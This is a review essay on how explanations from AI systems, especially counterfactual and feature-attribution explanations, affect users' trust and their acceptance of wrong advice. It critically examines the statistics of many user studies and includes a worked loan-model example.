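In an exploratory analysis, people who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate estimates in their own ratings. Belief in a system's competence is one reason people follow wrong advice, but these participants did not rate the system as more competent. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the presence of an explanation may have made the system seem open, and therefore trustworthy. This is a guess, because they did not measure perceived openness.

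Sieker and colleagues found that participants rated a system as more competent when it explained its wrong answers, but Hunsicker and colleagues did not. The form of the explanations may partly account for the difference. A sentence about metal spheres shows an ability that a one-word answer does not. A chart that counts a good grade as a negative shows no comparable ability, and participants who check it find a mistake in addition to the wrong answer.

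### Higher reliability ratings without more trust

An explanation can make a system seem more reliable without making people trust it more. In the 2025 study *Engaging with AI*, 108 people each made 20 choices between two meals for someone with type 2 diabetes. They chose first alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of support, two of which were explanations. One group of 18 read a short written reason, and another saw the meal photographs with the foods outlined and labelled. Participants rated AI on seven-point scales before and after the task.

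| | Reliability before | Reliability after | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanations | 4.72 | 5.56 | 5.17 | 4.89 |
| Visual explanations | 5.28 | 6.00 | 5.33 | 5.06 |
| AI and user confidence levels | 5.00 | 5.72 | 5.22 | 5.00 |

Perceived reliability rose significantly with both kinds of explanation, while trust fell slightly but not significantly. The researchers suggest that trust also depends on how transparent a system is and how much control the user keeps. Another possibility is that some participants learned from the explanations and became more confident in their own choices. Average trust was lower after the task with all six kinds of support, so the decline was not specific to explanations.

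The rise in reliability ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants rated how reliable they had found AI's responses in general before the task, but rated this particular AI afterwards. Someone used to a mediocre chatbot could rate a decent meal adviser higher even if the explanations had no effect. The trust ratings are even harder to compare, because none of the questions listed for the start of the study uses the word "trust". The closest one is about how likely people are to use AI for decisions.

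The study also had no group that saw the AI's suggestions alone. The closest comparison is the group that saw confidence percentages for the AI and for themselves, but no reasons. Their reliability ratings rose by 0.72 points, the same as with visual explanations. That rise was not statistically significant because individual ratings varied more, but it suggests that people may have been impressed by the suggestions themselves, which were right for about 78% of the choices.

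### Explaining a model's mistakes

The explanations in these experiments presented grounds for the system's answer. Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, instead explained why a model had gone wrong. The model forecast monthly sales for stores belonging to Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch retailer that was considering more complex forecasting methods. An error counted as large if it satisfied

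error > Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

Here a quarter of the errors fall below Q1 and three quarters fall below Q3. This is a common rule for finding outliers.

For each large error, the method uses LIME to find the inputs that mattered most to the forecast. It replaces each of them in turn with random values from the normal range for well-predicted stores and runs the model again. It keeps the altered versions whose error is no longer large. From these it calculates a "reasonable range" for each input, from one standard deviation below the average to one above.

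In one example, the store's floor area was about 2,014, above the reasonable range of 972 to 1,725. Its advertising costs, number of transactions, staff numbers and contract hours were also above their ranges. An analyst could see that the model had failed on an unusually large and busy store. The method is closely related to counterfactual explanation. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, the thesis that includes this study, uses "contrastive" and "counterfactual" interchangeably.

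The study's 75 participants included practitioners and researchers. Those who saw the explanations answered 81.1% of factual questions about the model's predictions correctly. They understood the large errors significantly better than a control group did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in trust, support for deployment or how well they thought the model performed.

This null result contrasts with the findings on wrong answers about pictures. Lucic and colleagues told people that a forecast was badly wrong and showed them the conditions under which the model failed. That gives an analyst a reason to be careful with forecasts for large stores, and perhaps some reassurance that the errors follow a pattern. These two reactions could cancel out in an average. The explanations also didn't change the model's accuracy, so ratings of its performance arguably shouldn't have changed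 either. With 75 people, though, the study can't rule out small effects.

*User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues that had a different outcome. The experiment used a simulated aid for spotting objects in images. People quickly lost trust in the aid when they saw it make mistakes, unless they had received an explanation for the mistakes. Dzindolet and colleagues warned that this extra trust might be unwarranted. Users who know why a system fails may excuse its errors, even though the errors are just as frequent.

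### A weak correlation across 90 studies

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined results from 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. They started from 1,305 search results and excluded studies that did not report the necessary statistics. They focused on non-generative AI, so their result provides little evidence about explanations written by chatbots.

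The average correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). The paper reports it as both 0.196 and 0.194, and describes it as both "moderate" and "weak". "Weak" is the better word, since differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust. If both followed a bell-shaped curve, about 56% of people with above-average explainability scores would have above-average trust, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

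The narrow confidence interval describes only the average, and results varied considerably between studies. Atf and Lewis report that 78.3% of this variation (the I² statistic) reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Given their estimate of those differences, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly lie between about zero and 0.37. A null result like that of Lucic and colleagues is therefore compatible with a positive average.

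The variety of the studies helps explain the spread. By the paper's count, 17 focused on data governance and ethics, 22 on algorithmic transparency and reducing bias, and 18 on interface design. Sixty measured trust with surveys or questionnaires, and 30 with methods such as interviews and observation. A single average may not describe all of these well.

Atf and Lewis write that explainability increases trust, but a correlation can't establish that. People who already trust a system may be more likely to call its explanations clear, and a polished interface could raise both ratings. Experiments that randomly assign people to see an explanation avoid these problems, but pooling their results with survey results brings the problems back.

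The correlation also does not show whether the trust was deserved. Suppose one bank's loan model is right 95% of the time and another's is right 60% of the time, and explanations raise trust in both by the same amount. Both results would raise the average correlation, even though the second bank's staff would now trust a poor model more. The correlation does not show whether anyone became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, either.

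### Observed performance and first impressions

Users judge a system's competence by its visible performance as well as its explanations. In the experiment by Sieker and colleagues, participants who saw no explanations rated the system's competence 2.8 points higher when its answers were right than when they were wrong. Adding an explanation to a wrong answer raised the rating by about a third of a point. The contrast was extreme, since participants compared obvious successes with obvious failures, but it suggests that explanations have a limited effect when people can easily check the answer.

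Observed performance had less influence on the participants who rated job applicants. Large errors lowered perceived competence by only 0.18 points, probably because it is much harder to check whether someone suits a job than what a picture contains. Many professional uses of AI are closer to rating applicants. For example, a loan officer who never sees how refused loans would have turned out may give more weight to the explanations.

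Nourani and colleagues go further and suggest that understanding a system's logic matters more to trust than its past results, but their analysis doesn't establish this. They subtracted the accuracy students had observed from the accuracy students perceived, and analysed the difference. This shows that senseless highlighting biased the estimates, but not how much the estimates changed when the classifier was right 95% of the time instead of 70%. The paper also cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which the accuracy people observed affected trust more than the accuracy they were told.

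A description of a system can affect a user's opinion of it before it produces any output. Chu and colleagues gave people a simulated system that assessed job interviews and suggested improvements. They described its AI model to some participants as basic and to others as more advanced. Those told it was more advanced agreed more with the system's assessments, rated the system more favourably and were more willing to use its output. The description did not explain any particular assessment, yet it had much the same effect as a persuasive explanation is supposed to have.

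This raises a problem for studies that compare an explanation with no explanation. An explanation gives reasons, but it may also make the system look more advanced, as a flattering description does. Showing some participants an explanation with irrelevant or random content helps to separate these effects. If ratings rise as much with empty reasons as with real ones, people are probably responding to the appearance of sophistication. The students who saw senseless highlighting on cats and dogs gave lower estimates, so they were clearly paying attention to the content.

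Early experience of a system can also have a lasting influence. Chu and colleagues review an experiment in which people who first saw the strengths of a video recognition system formed a better impression of it, while those who first saw its weaknesses relied more on themselves. Explanations made some users overconfident about how well they understood the system. In another study they review, errors early in a session reduced reliance for a long time, while later errors did so only briefly.

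Expertise may affect who forms such impressions. In a task of classifying insects and other arthropods, only people who knew the subject formed first impressions based on the order in which errors appeared, perhaps because novices didn't notice the errors. An experienced loan officer who sees the model misjudge the first two files could therefore think poorly of it for weeks, while a trainee might miss both errors and remember only that the model gave sensible reasons.

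## Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation of a loan refusal describes a slightly different application that the model would have approved. People often explain everyday events by working out what would have had to be different, so many researchers expect them to find counterfactuals easy to follow, but few have checked. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included any test with users.

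### Finding the nearest application that the model approves

Let x be the original application, f(x) the model's output for it and y' the output the applicant wants. An algorithm has to find an altered application, x', that changes the output to y' while staying as close as possible to x. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a formula for this, which Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, give as

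min over x', max over λ: λ (f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

The first term is large when the output for x' is far from the desired one. The second, d(x, x'), is the distance between the two applications. The number λ sets how much the output matters compared with the distance.

Take an invented model that uses only two features, income and the size of the loan, both in thousands of dollars:

score = 4 × income − loan

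The model approves an application if the score is at least 0, so it approves loans of up to four times the applicant's income. An applicant who earns $45,000 asks for $200,000. Her score is 180 − 200 = −20, so the model rejects her application.

To measure distance, the algorithm needs to compare changes in income with changes in the loan. A common solution, which Le and colleagues use, is to divide each change by how much that feature typically varies between people (its median absolute deviation). If this is 10 for income and 40 for loans, the distance is the change in income divided by 10, plus the change in the loan divided by 40.

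| Application | Income | Loan | Score | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | 200 | −20 | 0 |
| Slightly higher income | 48 | 200 | −8 | 0.3 |
| Higher income | 50 | 200 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Smaller loan | 45 | 180 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Some of each | 47.5 | 190 | 0 | 0.5 |

The desired output y' is a score of 0. If λ is 0.001, the formula gives 0.064 + 0.3 = 0.364 for an income of 48 and 0.5 for an income of 50. The algorithm would choose 48 because its total is lower, although the model would still reject that application. If λ is 0.01, the total for 48 rises to 0.94 and the total for 50 stays at 0.5. Maximizing over λ therefore moves the algorithm towards applications that the model would approve.

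The last three applications in the table are equally good answers, and so is every mixture between them. A small change in the distance measure would break the tie. If loans typically varied by 50 instead of 40, the smaller loan would be the closest, at 0.4. If the algorithm used straight-line distance, the mixture would be the closest, at about 0.35. So whether the applicant reads that she should earn more or borrow less can depend on a technical choice unrelated to why the model refused her.

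None of these counterfactuals shows whether the refusal was right. The formula contains the model's output but not whether the applicant would repay. Two people with the same income and request get the same counterfactuals, even if one would repay and the other would default. If people could in fact afford loans of five times their income, the model would be wrong to refuse this applicant, but it would still be true that the model would approve her at $50,000.

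Researchers use many variations on this search. Le and colleagues, who note that the 2017 method can be unstable, used a later one by Russell that handles categories as well as numbers. Warren and colleagues adjusted one feature in fixed steps until the output changed. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) replaced as few measurements as possible in a patient's hospital record with those of other patients. Designers can also rule out impossible changes, such as moving a house to another postcode.

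An algorithm can't account for obstacles missing from its data, such as childcare that stops an applicant from working more hours. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos studied this problem in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025) by asking people to choose courses for students whose internship applications had failed. People who saw a counterfactual got no more students accepted than those who saw a simple list of reasons, and their students took longer to be accepted when the course timetable made the suggested route slow. Showing two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate but did not remove the delay.

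The counterfactuals in the table are *point counterfactuals*, which give a single value for each feature. An *interval counterfactual* gives a range for each feature, and the model's output should change for every combination within the ranges. In the loan example, the model would approve any income from $48,000 to $52,000 combined with any loan from $172,000 to $192,000. Even the least favourable combination, an income of $48,000 and a loan of $192,000, has a score of 0, which is enough for approval. The applicant learns that she has some flexibility, and the officer learns a little more about how the model behaves.

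### Trust compared with other explanations and with none

Warren and colleagues tested counterfactuals with a simulated app that predicted whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The 127 participants first guessed the app's decision in 40 cases, seeing the actual decision after each guess. One group also read counterfactuals, for instance that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. A second group read causal explanations, for instance that John was over the limit because he drank four units. A control group read only that he was over the limit. All three groups then predicted the app's decisions in 40 new cases without help and filled in Hoffman and colleagues' eight-statement trust questionnaire.

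Trust averaged 26.15 with counterfactuals and 20.21 with causal explanations on a scale from 8 to 40, a large and significant difference. However, the counterfactual group's score was not significantly higher than the control group's average of 23.12 (p = 0.101). Roughly half of the gap between the two kinds of explanation came from the causal group trusting the system less than the control group did. Warren and colleagues suggest that causal explanations disappointed people because they added no new information, while a counterfactual at least supplied an alternative value.

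The groups ranked in the same order on all eight statements, which Warren and colleagues take as a sign that counterfactuals increased trust slightly compared with no explanation. But the same people answered all eight, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. With only about 42 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference of three points. The counterfactual group did understand the system modestly better than the control group. It predicted 63.6% of the app's decisions correctly, compared with 59.0% for the control group and about 50% expected from guessing.

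*AI Trust* (de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants trusted a system more when it gave feature attributions than when it gave counterfactuals. The researchers analysed data from 211 of the 215 people they recruited. Each participant played a game of deciding which mushrooms were safe to eat, once with advice from a model that was 96% accurate in testing and once with advice from one that was 60% accurate. After each game, participants rated the system on eight traits, including reliability, competence and predictability, so this measure is fairly close to perceived maturity.

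| | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the systems (0 to 7) | 4.98 | 4.60 | 4.50 |
| Advice followed from the 96%-accurate system | 93% | 84% | 84% |
| Advice followed from the 60%-accurate system | 75% | 81% | 84% |

People who saw counterfactuals and people who saw no explanation did not differ significantly in their ratings or in how often they followed the advice. Feature attributions significantly raised the ratings, and they made people follow the good system more and the poor system less. Explanations had no significant effect on a second measure, which asked people how much they trusted the system.

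De Brito Duarte and colleagues warn about over-trust, because attributions raised ratings even for the poor system. But the participants' behaviour suggests that the attributions also helped them notice its weakness. The behavioural figures combine right and wrong advice, so they show that people responded to the system's overall quality, not that they could pick out its errors. The system's accuracy mattered far more than any explanation, with an average rating of 5.34 for the good system and 4.05 for the poor one.

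In 2026, Brown and colleagues found a similar order among professionals. They showed 39 nurses and physicians five synthetic patients whom a model had classed as likely to deteriorate. For each patient, the clinicians saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a rule, in random order, and rated from −2 to +2 how far they agreed that each had increased their trust in the model's predictions. The averages were 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Attributions scored significantly higher than the other two in these ratings, but not when the clinicians judged each type in general at the end.

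All three averages are above zero, but that is weak evidence that the explanations increased trust. No clinician judged the patients without explanations, and people may not know how much an explanation has changed their minds. The model also gave the same verdict for all five patients, and the researchers had chosen cases that an expert clinician considered high-risk. The results therefore don't show whether the clinicians would have trusted a wrong prediction just as much. Of the 39 clinicians, 18 wanted to see more than one type of explanation together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals.

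A few other studies are more favourable to counterfactuals. Le and colleagues found higher trust than with no explanation in two experiments with 90 people each, but their counterfactuals explained how confident the model was instead of why it had chosen its answer. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022), 286 people received one of seven kinds of explanation or none. Participants rated counterfactuals as more explainable than probability scores, but explanations did not change how often they took the system's advice. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) comes closest to testing whether people can judge a system's fitness. Participants tried to tell a flawed game-playing AI from a normal one, and 90% succeeded after seeing generated counterfactual images, significantly more than without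 them. Counterfactuals from a simpler method were less helpful and often confused people.

### Point and interval counterfactuals for house prices

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared both forms of counterfactual with feature attributions and with no explanation. The 236 participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses with help from a model that used ten features, such as living area, garden size and year of construction. Each counterfactual described changes that would lower the model's estimate by €50,000. The interval version gave ranges that each covered 10% of the feature's full range. Within each group, the explanations were shown to different people as sentences, tables or graphics, so that the result would not depend on one awkward design.

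The experiment had three parts:

- **Estimating with help.** For 20 houses, participants saw the features, the model's estimate and any explanation. They gave their own estimate and then learned the true price.
- **Predicting the model.** For another 20 houses, they saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the model's output. They then saw both answers and any explanation.
- **Choosing who decides.** For 30 houses, they chose whether to make the estimate themselves or leave it to the AI, before seeing the AI's answer. Three of the ten features were hidden for half of the houses. A better final score meant a better chance of winning a £50 gift card.

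In the first part, people who saw interval counterfactuals made smaller errors than people who saw no explanation. The difference was statistically significant, at about 0.16 standard deviations after a transformation that made the errors easier to analyse. Errors were also smaller with point counterfactuals, by about 0.12 standard deviations, and with attributions, by about 0.10, but neither of these differences was significant.

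Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the types of explanation, so their claim that intervals are clearly superior is too strong. The estimates for point and interval counterfactuals are close together, although one is just within the usual limit for significance and the other (p = 0.079) is just outside it. The results are consistent with intervals being better than points or with the two being equally useful.

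The researchers interpret the smaller errors as better understanding of the model, but participants may simply have moved closer to the model's estimate, which they could see as they made their own. Doing so would probably reduce their errors even if they didn't understand the model, because in the last part of the experiment people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they left the estimate to the AI. The second part tested understanding more directly, and the groups did not differ significantly. Interval counterfactuals did not help people predict the model's output or estimate prices without its help.

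In the third part, when all ten features were visible, people who had seen interval counterfactuals left the decision to the AI significantly more often than the control group. Point counterfactuals and attributions had no significant effect. Intervals multiplied the estimated odds that a given person would choose the AI by about 54. The estimate is probably this large because many participants chose the AI almost always or almost never, so it is a poor guide to how much a typical person changed. When features were hidden, all groups chose the AI for most houses, and the explanations made no significant difference.

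The study by Röber and colleagues is some of the better evidence that a counterfactual can affect perceived maturity, because participants had something at stake and chose whether to delegate before they saw the AI's answer or a new explanation. Delegating was often sensible, since the AI was usually more accurate than they were. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, so it is unclear whether intervals would have made people equally willing to delegate to an inaccurate model.

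### Interactive counterfactuals in a loan game

The loan simulation that Sunny published in October 2025 included a bad model. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with a list of important features, 3.87 with a more detailed explanation that gave context, and 4.22 with an interactive explanation that let participants question the system. The paper also calls this last type interactive counterfactuals. Sunny adds that people accepted even the bad system more readily when they could follow or challenge its reasoning.

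That would be an important result, but there is very little evidence for it. The experiment had 15 participants in four conditions, so each average comes from three or four people. Sunny writes that this was enough to detect medium-sized effects, but detecting them with four separate groups would normally take well over a hundred people. The paper gives no figures for acceptance of the bad system. It also gives the number of loan applications per person as five in one place and 15 in another.

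Sunny reports that trust differed significantly between conditions (p < 0.05) but leaves out the test statistic. If the 15 people were divided as evenly as possible, a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives an F statistic of about 2.5, below the 3.6 or so needed for significance at that level. The result would be significant if each person's ratings of the two systems were counted as separate observations, but two ratings from one person are not independent.

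The design also can't separate the effect of counterfactuals from the effect of interaction, because every group that saw counterfactuals could also query them. People may just have enjoyed asking questions. The simulation is best treated as a preliminary study that suggests a question for a larger one.

### Rejecting wrong answers from an AI

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) tested whether counterfactuals help people reject an AI's wrong answers. Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke patients lifting a hand to the mouth and assessed the quality of the movement. They made a first assessment alone, then a final one after seeing the AI's score with an explanation.

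Each participant worked under two conditions. In one, a chart showed the three features that mattered most to the AI's score, such as the elbow's range of movement, for the patient's affected and unaffected sides. In the other, participants saw the same chart plus written counterfactuals, which gave the feature values at which the AI would have chosen a different score. Lee and Chew hoped the counterfactuals would make people think more critically. They chose eight cases for each condition, three that the AI got right and five that it got wrong.

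With counterfactuals, participants accepted fewer wrong scores, but also fewer right ones. Lee and Chew report these changes as shares of all decisions. It is more informative to divide them by the number of wrong or right scores that each group saw:

| Change after adding counterfactuals | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong scores accepted | 11 of 35 (31%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Fewer right scores accepted | 6 of 21 (29%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

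Therapists seem mostly to have become more likely to reject any score, since their acceptance of right and wrong scores fell by almost the same proportion. They made five more correct decisions overall only because most of the AI's scores were wrong. If the AI had been right in five cases out of eight, the same shifts would have prevented about seven errors and caused about ten. Laypeople seem more to have become better at telling right scores from wrong ones, since they rejected many more wrong scores and only a few more right ones. They would have made fewer errors overall even with the more accurate AI.

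The benefit looks smaller on another of the paper's measures. Lee and Chew used the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that here runs from 0 to 100, to compare participants' final assessments with the ones they had made alone. When the AI was wrong, laypeople's scores dropped by 18.0 points with the chart alone and by 14.0 with counterfactuals, while therapists' scores dropped by 8.6 and 2.8. So the AI's errors misled both groups even with counterfactuals. Part of the difference in accepted scores may also have existed before anyone saw an explanation, because people can agree with the AI by coincidence.

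When the system gave counterfactuals, participants rated their trust in it at 45.20 out of 100, compared with 73.78 for the chart alone. They also found it less useful, more frustrating and more work, and were less inclined to use it in practice. Lee and Chew point out that 45.20 is closer to the AI's success rate in the experiment, 37.5%. But a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy, and the AI normally did much better than in these eight selected cases. In testing, its F1 scores were about 93 for range of movement and 79 for whether patients compensated with other parts of the body. The lower ratings suited the eight cases, but a hospital that used them to judge the system's maturity would underestimate it.

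The experiment was small, so these calculations could change a good deal with more participants. It still shows how an explanation could help people reject bad answers while making the system less attractive to them.

### Unjustified beliefs about causes

Counterfactuals can also mislead people about the world outside the model. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. An AI had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. Some participants also read counterfactuals about nine factors, including his education, sleep and clothes. For example, they read that the AI would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

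Such a statement can be true of a model that has learned from correlations. Well-paid people may be more likely to have plants in their offices, for example, but that doesn't mean Tom will earn more if he buys one. To separate correlation from causation, Tešić and Hahn asked participants whether they would expect people with the factor to have higher salaries, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to increase his own.

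In the first experiment, with 93 people, those who read counterfactuals were significantly more willing to recommend the changes than those who saw only the AI's prediction. Their expectations about who earns more did not differ significantly, so the counterfactuals affected beliefs about causes but not about correlations. The effect was fairly small overall and not significant for education and type of employer, which people already regarded as causes of higher pay.

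The second experiment repeated the first with 271 new people and tested a correction. Half of them read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with a higher salary need not cause it. Participants who saw counterfactuals also read that the same applied to the explanations. The note significantly lowered their willingness to recommend the changes, to about the level of people who had seen no counterfactuals. This result is encouraging, but participants saw a reminder of the note before they answered the questions about each factor. A warning that users read only once, when they start using a system, might have a much smaller effect.

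Tešić and Hahn's result suggests how counterfactuals could distort people's judgement of whether an AI's prediction is correct, although they did not ask participants whether the prediction about Tom was correct. Suppose a loan model favours people who have kept the same phone number for ten years, and a counterfactual says that a refused applicant would have been approved if they had done so. If a loan officer concludes from this that keeping a phone number makes people repay, the officer has a bad reason to think the refusal was right.

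### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they compared counterfactuals with different things. Röber and colleagues list the drink-driving experiment among those that found an effect on trust, but that effect was clear only when counterfactuals were compared with causal explanations. When they were compared with no explanation, the results for trust ranged from no detectable effect in the mushroom game to a clear increase in the experiments on model confidence. Lee and Chew added counterfactuals to a feature chart, so their results measure the value of the extra information, not the effect of counterfactuals alone.

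The value of a counterfactual also depends on the task. A rejected applicant can ask for a smaller loan, but someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom can't change its smell. In the mushroom task, a counterfactual is useful only as a clue to how the model works, and a chart of important features may show this more directly. De Brito Duarte and colleagues also suggest that their participants lacked the background to make sense of counterfactuals. The kind of feature may matter too. Whichever explanation they had seen, people in the drink-driving experiment predicted the app's decisions more accurately from categories, such as whether someone had a full stomach, than from quantities such as body weight.

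Different measures of an explanation's effect can give different results, even within one experiment. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study of a simulated app for insulin doses, in which rules that contrasted one outcome with another made people feel they understood the system better. But these people predicted the app's advice no better than a control group, and they tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

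Counterfactuals also take more mental effort than simple reasons, because people have to keep the real case and the imagined one in mind. Warren and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which people looked at one picture when they heard a causal statement and at several when they heard a counterfactual. Lee and Chew's participants took 75 seconds per case with counterfactuals and 57 without. The extra effort might explain why they rejected more of the system's wrong answers and why they liked the system less. However, they had more text to read, so the extra time doesn't prove that they thought harder.

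People may try to save effort by treating a counterfactual as an example to match. In one of Le and colleagues' tasks, the model was more confident that an employee would resign if daily pay was lower. One participant had seen an example in which pay of 400 gave the highest confidence, and then had to choose between employees on 200, 201 and 247. The participant picked 247 because it was closest to 400, although the trend pointed to 200. A loan officer could make the same mistake with the two-feature model. After reading that the model would approve the applicant if she earned $50,000, the officer might expect it to approve the next person who earns that much, but the model will refuse if that person wants to borrow $250,000.

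## Why users accept wrong answers that come with explanations

Suppose a loan officer rightly decides to approve an application, then switches to refusal after a model recommends it and explains that the applicant's income is low. The explanation may have made the model's reasoning seem clear and the model therefore competent, so the officer trusted its judgement over their own. Or the model may have seemed like a colleague who shares responsibility for the decision because it gave reasons, so the officer checked its advice less carefully. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, examined both possibilities in an experiment with 200 people.

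### Positive and negative consultations

Matschak and colleagues distinguish two ways AI advice can change a person's decision. In a *positive consultation*, the person replaces a wrong first judgement with the AI's correct advice. In a *negative consultation*, the person abandons a correct first judgement for wrong advice, as the loan officer did. If the advice doesn't change the decision, they count the case as no consultation.

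The participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI. For 102 participants, the advice came with a SHAP feature attribution, while the other 98 saw only the advice. The model was originally right on 98% of test cases, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was right on only half of the cars in the experiment. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right, and they rated the task's difficulty at 5.78 out of 7 on average.

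On average, each person made about 1.0 negative consultations, in which they abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, and 0.6 positive ones, in which they corrected a wrong answer. These figures are counts, not rates. Someone whose first judgements are mostly right has more chances to make a negative consultation than a positive one, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that people preferred wrong advice.

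### Transparency, trust and responsibility

After the last car, participants rated the AI on three scales. The first, perceived transparency, included statements such as "It was easy for me to understand the inner workings of this AI." The second, competence-based trust, measured whether they thought the AI was capable and knowledgeable about car prices, which is close to perceived maturity, though only for this task. The third measured how responsible they thought the AI was for the outcome.

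Matschak and colleagues then estimated how these ratings were related to one another and to negative consultations:

| Link | Coefficient | p |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing explanations → perceived transparency | 0.192 | 0.006 |
| Perceived transparency → trust in competence | 0.796 | < 0.001 |
| Perceived transparency → responsibility assigned to the AI | 0.664 | < 0.001 |
| Trust in competence → negative consultations | 0.265 | 0.019 |
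| Responsibility assigned to the AI → negative consultations | 0.327 | < 0.001 |
| Perceived transparency → negative consultations, directly | −0.255 | 0.045 |

The coefficients appear to be in standard deviations. If so, a coefficient of 0.265 would mean that, among people whose other ratings were the same, those whose trust was one standard deviation higher made about a quarter of a standard deviation more negative consultations.

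The indirect effect through trust is 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211, and the one through responsibility is 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217. Adding the direct effect gives the total:

−0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173

Overall, people who found the AI more transparent abandoned right answers somewhat more often (the total effect is significant, p = 0.015), because the two indirect effects outweighed the direct one.

Among people who trusted the AI equally and gave it equal responsibility, those who found it more transparent were less likely to follow its wrong advice (the direct effect), perhaps because they used the explanations to check the advice. It may be hard to get this benefit without also increasing trust. Ratings of transparency and trust were closely correlated (0.774), so people who thought they understood the AI usually also thought it was competent.

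None of the separate paths to positive consultations was significant. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations make people rely on AI more without helping them see when they should. But the total effect of transparency on positive consultations was significant and almost the same size, at 0.174. A simpler reading is that people who found the AI more transparent changed their minds more often whether its advice was right or wrong, as a stronger acceptance bias would predict.

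### Limits of the mediation analysis

Only the explanations were randomly assigned, so the best evidence of their effects is the difference between the group that saw them and the group that didn't. Explanations clearly made the AI seem more transparent. But the correlation between seeing explanations and making negative consultations was only 0.105, or about 0.3 more per person over the 12 cars. With 200 people, that isn't statistically significant (p is about 0.14). The correlation between seeing explanations and trust in the AI's competence was similarly weak, at 0.097. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that explanations made people trust the AI more or accept more wrong answers.

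The evidence for the later links in the chain comes from comparing people who gave different ratings, and these people may have differed in other ways. Someone who is generally impressed by technology might find an AI transparent, think it competent and follow its advice, without any of these causing another. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) explains that randomizing a treatment does not solve this problem for a mediator, the variable in the middle of a causal chain. The analysis has to assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the mediator and the outcome, and researchers can't test that assumption directly. They can calculate how strong such a factor would have to be to overturn the result, but Matschak and colleagues do not report this calculation among their robustness checks.

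Cause and effect could also be reversed. Participants rated responsibility after making their decisions, so following the AI's advice may have raised their ratings. One of the statements they rated was "I feel that this outcome is largely due to the AI's estimation." Someone who had adopted the AI's answer for several cars could agree simply because it was true. A stronger test would vary responsibility directly, for example by telling some loan officers that they will have to defend each decision and others that they won't.

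### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

An earlier and much larger project, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), provides better evidence that explanations themselves make people accept more advice. Its studies involved 1,626 people and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone (84% for the reviews and 65% for the LSAT questions).

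The comparison groups saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted passages for the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out. For beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with confidence levels alone and 88% with explanations added.

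These participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, and copying the AI would not have earned them the extra bonuses for high accuracy on the review tasks. So explanations can lead people to accept more wrong answers even when they get feedback and have a reason to be careful.

Book reviews were an exception. Explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's errors in this task may have been obvious to people, who then learned to rely on it less. This fits with participants' reports, since those who judged book reviews were the most likely to say they had ignored the AI.

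The same paper helps explain why many earlier studies found that explanations improved decisions. In the studies it reviews, the AI was usually much better at the task than people. In one, people working alone identified deceptive hotel reviews 51.1% of the time, people with AI support 74.6% of the time, and the AI alone 87.0% of the time. With an AI that good, an explanation can improve decisions just by persuading people to accept more of the AI's answers.

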